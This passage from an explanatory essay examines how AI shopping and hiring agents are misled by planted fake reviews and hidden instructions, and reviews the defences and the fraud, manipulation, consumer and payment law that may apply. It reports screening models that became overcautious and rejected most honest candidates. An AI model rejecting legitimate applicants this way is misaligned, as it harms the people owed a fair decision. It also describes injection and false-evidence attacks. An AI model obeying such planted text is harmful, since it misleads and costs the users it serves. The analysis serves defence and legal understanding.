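| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older models most, and brought all four to a similar level. But it depends on the model following instructions, which an injection interferes with. A payment page that requires the user to press a button before proceeding would be more reliable, because the agent could not skip that step.

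Every approval request takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. Approval also protects users only from purchases that look wrong. If a fake review causes the agent to recommend a loud kettle as quiet, the user will see a reasonable price and a plausible recommendation, and will probably approve.

### Checking a claim against other sources

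An agent can defend itself against false evidence by looking for a second source. Suppose one review in ten is false and the agent believes a claim only if two reviews support it. If the reviews are independent, both will be false about 1% of the time. If one person wrote both, the figure is still about 10%, even though the agent has become more confident.

In Chen, Ren and colleagues' experiment with search agents, three planted sources that agreed fooled the agents more often than a single source did. To check a claim usefully, an agent therefore has to find out who wrote the sources, or look for evidence that the seller cannot easily produce, such as a laboratory test or a safety regulator's register. Each check takes more searches and time, and for a new product there may be nothing to find.

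Platforms can help by verifying sellers' identities and marking reviews that come from real purchases. An agent that accepts only verified sellers avoids many cloned shops, but it also excludes honest sellers who have just opened, and verified sellers can still exaggerate. Similarly, an agent that counts only reviews with a purchase record discards honest reviews by people who bought the product elsewhere.

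### Doubting false evidence without doubting everything

An agent trained to ignore commands in documents must still treat most of the information in them as true, or it would be useless for shopping and screening.

A trainer can usually tell how an agent should respond to an injected command from the text and the user's request alone. If the user asked for a summary and the page contains an instruction to buy something, the agent should not buy it. But the right response to a factual claim depends on whether the claim is true. A customer could honestly write that a kettle is noisy, and a rival seller could post the same sentence dishonestly. Training on that sentence could not teach the agent to tell the two reviews apart.

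An agent that is suspicious of all claims rejects many true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false. An agent that cannot tell which ones they are, and dismisses 40% of all claims, avoids 20 false ones but loses 380 true ones. Now suppose that 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones come with a purchase record. Because the record helps distinguish true claims from false ones, an agent that believes only claims with a record keeps 760 true claims and accepts five false ones.

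Suspicion caused similar problems in experiments. When Mu and colleagues told screening models to reject cheats, the models also accepted fewer honest candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so cautious that it rejected most of the honest OpenClaw cases.

Asking agents to check claims should have fewer drawbacks than asking them to be suspicious, but the search agents tested by Bi and colleagues seldom looked for independent evidence, even after a warning. The control program in CAVEAT, which made shopping agents verify a choice before buying, worked much better, though the correct facts were available in the shops where it was tested.

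The sensible level of doubt also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A shopper who can return a kettle for free loses little by believing a false review, but an applicant loses much more if a suspicious screener wrongly rejects them. An employer therefore has more reason to check a surprising qualification with the university than to discount it.

Developers could try to train agents to judge product claims better in simulated shops, where the developers know which claims are true. An attacker model would invent evidence, and the agent would earn a reward for choosing the best product anyway. As with other adversarial training, the agent might learn to recognize one attacker's fakes and miss other kinds. The training would also need honest pages with equally surprising claims, such as an unknown brand whose kettle really is the quietest, so that the agent would lose reward for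 dismissing true claims.

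## How the law treats deceiving a machine

A shopper whose agent buys the wrong kettle because of a planted review may want compensation from whoever planted it. The obvious claim is fraud, but fraud law developed around people lying to each other. If only a program read the review, the defendant can argue that they deceived nobody.

Some legislatures have passed laws that cover deceiving a machine. Ordinary fraud in German law requires that a person be deceived, so in 1986 Germany added the offence of computer fraud, which covers using false data to influence the result of a computer's processing. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine that responds without human involvement. The prosecutor must prove dishonesty and an intent to gain or to cause a loss, but not that anyone believed the lie.

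American prosecutors often use the federal wire fraud statute, which has no such provision. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications. The Supreme Court has held that the falsehood must be material, roughly meaning that it could influence the decision of whoever receives it. Two cryptocurrency cases have tested how this requirement applies when the recipient is software.

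### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

In May 2024, prosecutors charged the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno with wire fraud and two related conspiracies. They alleged that in April 2023 the brothers took about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds of trading on Ethereum, a public network that records cryptocurrency transactions. The brothers allegedly lured other traders' bots with bait transactions, used false data to see the bots' trades early, and substituted trades of their own.

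The brothers did not deny what they had done. Their lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), arguing that the indictment did not identify a single false statement that could have changed the bots' trades. They said the bait transactions were real offers that the brothers went through with. The allegedly false data went to a program whose code anyone could read. The lawyers argued that if the code allowed the program to release the information, the release could not be the result of a trick.

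The brothers' lawyers also argued that the false data came too late to matter, because the bots had already committed to their trades. They said the brothers had no duty to volunteer information to strangers on a network whose users do not rely on trust. They questioned whether fraud law should protect the bots' owners, since the bots made money by trading just before and after other people's orders, at those people's expense. They also argued that the brothers had no warning that their conduct might be a crime, because another trader had openly published a trap for such bots in 2021, apparently without being prosecuted.

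The case went to trial anyway. Prosecutors called the scheme a high-speed bait-and-switch and stressed that the brothers had planned it for months. Their evidence included online searches about how to launder cryptocurrency and how long prosecutors have to bring charges. Yona reports in *Jury Deadlocked on Alleged Cryptocurrency Heist by MIT-Educated Brothers* that the jurors could not agree on whether the brothers had willfully made a fraudulent misrepresentation. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025, after three days of deliberation.

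On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of every charge. She found no material misrepresentation, even on the reading of the evidence most favourable to the prosecution. The receiving program never checked the false entries, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" (opinion quoted in Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*). She accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of the software, but did not think this made it fraud. She also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

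According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke wrote that in acquitting the brothers she was not deciding whether their conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. She also did not hold that software cannot be defrauded. Her reasoning relied on the program having ignored the false data, so it might not protect someone whose false data a program read and acted on.

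That distinction matters for AI agents. A fake review that makes an agent choose a different kettle affects its recipient's behaviour. White text in a CV that the employer's software never extracts is closer to the unchecked entries in the Peraire-Bueno case. Shops and job sites also generally have terms of use, so a defendant could not describe them the way Clarke described Ethereum.

### Eisenberg and the argument that the code allowed it

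Avraham Eisenberg made a similar argument about Mango Markets, an automated cryptocurrency platform. In October 2022 he traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, then used his holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' money. He called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation.

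Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions on May 23, 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that he overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not sufficiently connected the trading to New York, where they held the trial. That reason has no bearing on whether the trading was lawful. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved a false statement.

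The wire fraud ruling depended on what a person tells a program by pressing a button marked "borrow". Prosecutors said that Eisenberg had presented his collateral as valuable and implied that he would repay the loan. Subramanian rejected both claims because the platform measured the collateral's value itself and he saw no evidence that borrowing there required repayment. The platform had no terms of service, so in his view the button could just as well have had a different label.

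Prosecutors have appealed Avraham Eisenberg's acquittal. In their brief of December 22, 2025, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango Markets' user guide included instructions for borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare the platform to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people controlled the platform and could pause it.

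The comparison with banks is strong, because someone who enters a false income in an online loan application has lied to the bank even if no employee reads the form. But that person gave a false answer to a specific question. Eisenberg pressed a button that required very little information, and the price the platform measured was the actual price at the time, although he had caused it. A job applicant who lists an invented degree is much closer to the loan applicant who lied than to Eisenberg.

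The argument that anything the code allows is lawful also has limits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court did not apply it to the trades that moved the token's price on other platforms, and instead judged those trades by their impact on the wider market. One platform's rules may define what its own users can expect, but they don't make it lawful to mislead people elsewhere.

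### Two Norwegian day traders and a predictable robot

Norway's ban on market manipulation covered trades that give misleading signals, even without a false statement. In *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) still acquitted two men who had independently discovered the same weakness in a trading robot.

The robot belonged to Timber Hill, an automated trading firm. It offered to buy and sell certain thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange and raised its prices after every purchase, however small. Each man bought a block of shares from the robot, made several small purchases to push its prices up, and sold everything back to it. They also did the reverse. Between November 2007 and March 2008, one made 243,000 kroner before costs in 42 episodes, and the other made 156,442 kroner in 30.

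A trial court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010 and confiscated part of their gains. An appeal court acquitted them the following year, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades met the statutory definition of manipulation. The small purchases suggested an interest in the shares that the men did not have, because they bought only to make the robot move its prices. The resulting prices were also artificial. The trades met the definition even though they were real and the men sometimes lost money on them.

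The judges disagreed about whether the conduct was still lawful. Norwegian law has an unwritten exception for acts that fall within a statute's wording but legislators did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, gave the example of an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to hide how much they want. This is accepted practice, even though it misleads the market about demand.

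Webster counted the men's clear intent to manipulate the price against them, but saw more reasons to acquit. Experts and other traders had described the method as generally accepted. The men had traded openly, given no false information, and were too small to do the market much harm. Timber Hill had since corrected the robot, so the men had helped to remove an inefficiency. A firm might knowingly choose a simple program and accept the occasional loss because a better program would cost more. Webster was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program, but favoured acquittal "under tvil" (with doubt).

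Judge Tønder, in dissent, replied that a human trader would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the robot repeated the same mistake for months. Tønder added that the men had created artificial prices only to profit from them, and that they could have reported the flaw to the regulator if they had wanted to expose it. Tønder was also not convinced that only Timber Hill had suffered, because a bank's head of derivatives had complained to the exchange several times about price swings.

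The dissent's point about repetition applies with some force to AI agents, because the same planted review can keep misleading them until someone changes the model or removes the review. The majority's best argument applies less well. Timber Hill was a professional firm that programmed its own robot and could compare the cost of better software with the cost of being exploited. A shopper who uses a company's agent hasn't made that comparison and can't correct the agent's weaknesses.

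The judgment is also limited as a precedent. It interpreted a European directive that the EU's Market Abuse Regulation has since replaced, and the majority stressed how little these trades could harm the market. A larger trader, or one who used false information, might well have lost.

### Why spoofing is easier to prosecute

Much of this argument doesn't arise under the American spoofing ban, which defines the forbidden act as placing orders with the intent to cancel them. In a case such as Coscia's, prosecutors can prove the spoofing charge by showing that the trader did this, without identifying a false statement or a person who believed it, even though the orders were meant for other people's algorithms.

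The ban's precise definition also makes it narrow. The Norwegian traders wanted their small purchases to go through, and the Peraire-Bueno brothers completed their bait transactions, so neither scheme fits the definition. The ban also applies only on regulated platforms. A similar law for AI agents would have to define the forbidden act precisely enough to exclude ordinary advertising and the many harmless instructions on the web. Legislators have already written such a definition for one kind of decoy, the fake review.

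### Fake reviews

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. Businesses also may not buy such reviews if they knew or should have known that the reviews were fake. The rule covers star ratings without text. Courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly break it.

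Another part of the rule covers a business that runs a review site and falsely presents it as independent. This would apply to some of the planted web content that misleads search agents, such as a kettle maker's "independent" comparison that ranks its own kettle first.

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also lists fake reviews among the practices that are always unfair.

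Bans on fake reviews should apply whether the reader is a person or an AI agent, because they concern what the seller did. A regulator does not have to show that a typical shopper would have believed the review. The law is therefore clearest about false evidence, the kind of decoy that developers find hardest to train models to resist.

The American rule may still not cover some machine-readable fakes. Under its definition, a consumer review must be published on a site or platform for receiving and displaying reviews. An invented rating that a seller puts in its own page's code, where no shopper can see it, might fall outside that definition. The FTC would then have to use its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

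### The average consumer and text that only software reads

Most other decoys aimed at shopping agents also fall under general rules, which regulators wrote with human readers in mind. In the EU and UK, a misleading practice is usually unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In the US, the FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably.

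A seller might hide an instruction in a product page to make AI agents recommend its kettle. The shopper never sees the instruction, so the seller could argue that it didn't reach or mislead a consumer. If the agent buys the kettle without asking, the seller could also argue that the consumer didn't make the decision. Asking how observant a person would be makes little sense when nobody can see the text.

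The opposing argument is that the shopper told the agent what to buy and pays the bill, so a message that changes the agent's choice changes how the consumer spends their money. The agent's recommendation is also part of the information the shopper uses to decide. If the seller has secretly influenced it, the shopper is missing a fact that most people would consider important. European law already treats hiding important information as potentially misleading.

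The second argument seems stronger when the agent recommends a purchase and a person approves it, because the law can still examine a human decision. It is less certain when the agent completes the purchase alone. A court could treat the agent's choice as the consumer's own, as contract law often does, but this would stretch a test based on a consumer's decision.

Replacing the average consumer with an average agent would create a different problem, because a seller could not easily know whether a page was lawful. Models differ greatly in which decoys fool them, and developers replace models every few months. A more workable test would be whether the seller put something on the page for software to act on, concealed it from people, and meant it to work against the shopper.

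In the US, the FTC's power over unfair practices may be more useful here than its power over deceptive ones, because the FTC would not need to show that anyone was misled. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A shopper can hardly avoid an instruction invisible on the screen, and small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. The FTC would still need evidence that the instruction changed what agents bought.

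Bans on deception are harder to apply to businesses that promote themselves without lying, such as the companies Microsoft found planting favourable instructions in assistants' memories, or shops that steer agents through the order of their search results. Some steering is already covered by other rules, though. The EU directive requires shops to disclose paid placement in search results, and the UK act requires a price to include unavoidable charges from the start. Since agents often overlook a late charge or give too much weight to a sponsored slot, such rules may protect them better than a ban on deception.

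The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online manipulation. The act could settle the matter by stating that a practice aimed at a consumer's agent counts as one aimed at the consumer.

### Hidden text in job applications and court filings

For an applicant, the legal risk depends more on whether the hidden text is false than on whether it is hidden. A lie about qualifications can be fraud whether or not a human reader can see it. Jon Andrewes, who became chief executive of an English hospice after inventing degrees and work experience, went to prison for it. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court also restored an order for him to pay about £97,000, which was all he had available. The court estimated that he had earned about £244,000 more than he would have earned honestly. His lies deceived people, but under the Fraud Act a lie submitted to a screening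 program could also count as fraud.

A hidden list of genuine skills is much less likely to be fraud, because it contains nothing false. An instruction to approve the applicant is harder to classify. An order is neither true nor false, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it implied something untrue, such as that it came from the employer. A bare "rank this applicant first" doesn't pose as the employer, but some injections do, such as the false notices of relaxed requirements that fooled several screening models in Mu and colleagues' experiment.

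Computer-misuse law covers commands more naturally, but it raises the question of permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly targets people who enter systems, or parts of systems, that they have no right to use. A job applicant has permission to upload a CV to a job site. A separate part of the act covers sending a command that intentionally causes damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. Prosecutors could argue that a corrupted ranking is such damage. The defence would reply that the program worked as designed and only read the document it was given.

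The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be a better fit, because it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data. An applicant's permission to submit a CV presumably does not extend to giving the software instructions. But a criminal case over one sentence of white text would usually be disproportionate.

Employers have a simpler remedy in contract law. Application forms commonly require applicants to confirm that their information is accurate and complete, and an employer that discovers a material lie after hiring someone can usually dismiss them. Before hiring, the employer can reject the application without having to make a legal claim. Rejection is probably the most common penalty, and it may also fall on honest applicants if a detector flags hidden text in a template they got from someone else.

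Lawyers have stricter duties than job applicants. An American example of hidden text in a court filing became public in August 2026. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it has no improper purpose and that its factual claims have support. A judge can fine or otherwise sanction a lawyer who breaches the rule. Professional rules also forbid dishonesty and conduct that interferes with justice. A hidden instruction to favour one side could break these rules even if no software obeyed it.

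Judges have already used Rule 11 in a different kind of AI case. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted invented cases from ChatGPT and stood by them when questioned. Those lawyers had trusted a machine too much. Hiding instructions for the court's software is arguably worse, because it is a deliberate attempt to exploit that kind of trust in others.

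### Who pays when an agent is fooled

A user whose agent is deceived is likely to bear the loss unless they can show that someone else is responsible. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions, so a shopper can't get out of a purchase just by saying that the agent made it.

The act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a seller's automated system if the system gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. But it refers to an error by the individual, so it is uncertain whether an error by the individual's agent counts. An ordinary "confirm order" page might also be enough to defeat the claim.

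A decision from Singapore shows how courts can handle contracts between programs. In 2017, a technical failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades at about 250 times the market price, which favoured the trading firm B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known when writing the program, and found no such knowledge.

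This approach would often help the victim of a decoy, because a seller who writes a hidden instruction knows what it is for. It helps less if the seller's AI agent wrote the misleading text, as the AI sellers in Tang and colleagues' experiment did without being asked to exaggerate. The Singapore judges were also dealing with programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. A language model's responses can vary, so perhaps nobody foresaw a particular sentence.

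The United Nations body for trade law, UNCITRAL, proposed a more direct rule in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. An automated system's actions generally count as those of the person who uses it. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller who planted an instruction to buy the deluxe kettle would probably lose under this rule. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

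The table gives a rough picture of who might compensate a shopper.

| Party | When it might have to pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | It lied, or the product does not match its description | The seller may be anonymous, abroad or gone |
| Card company or bank | The payment was unauthorised, or the goods never arrived | The user gave the agent permission to pay |
| Platform | It broke a duty of its own, such as the UK duty on fake reviews | US law largely protects sites from liability for other people's posts |
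| Developer of the agent | The agent did not work as promised | Standard terms limit liability |

Payment law will often be the most practical route, but it was not written for agents. US rules on bank transfers generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. A bank could argue that the same rule covers an agent with the customer's login. Credit card buyers can dispute a charge if the goods never arrived or were not what the seller had agreed to deliver, whoever placed the order.

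British banks must usually reimburse a customer, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks the customer into making a bank transfer. The rule refers to someone who manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer into sending money, so, as in the fraud cases, the question is whether deceiving a machine counts. A bank might refuse to pay because the fraudster deceived only the customer's AI agent. For credit card purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000, the card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation, but the buyer would still have to show that a false statement led to the purchase.

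Many European and British shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove deception to return a kettle that their agent bought because of a fake review. This doesn't help if the shop was a scam whose operators never intended to refund anyone, or if the shopper never learns that a better kettle was available.

AI developers are hard to hold responsible for the losses users suffer when someone deceives their agents. Developers' standard terms usually disclaim responsibility for wrong answers and cap damages at a small amount, although European consumer law limits such terms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the money a shopper loses by overpaying for a poor product.
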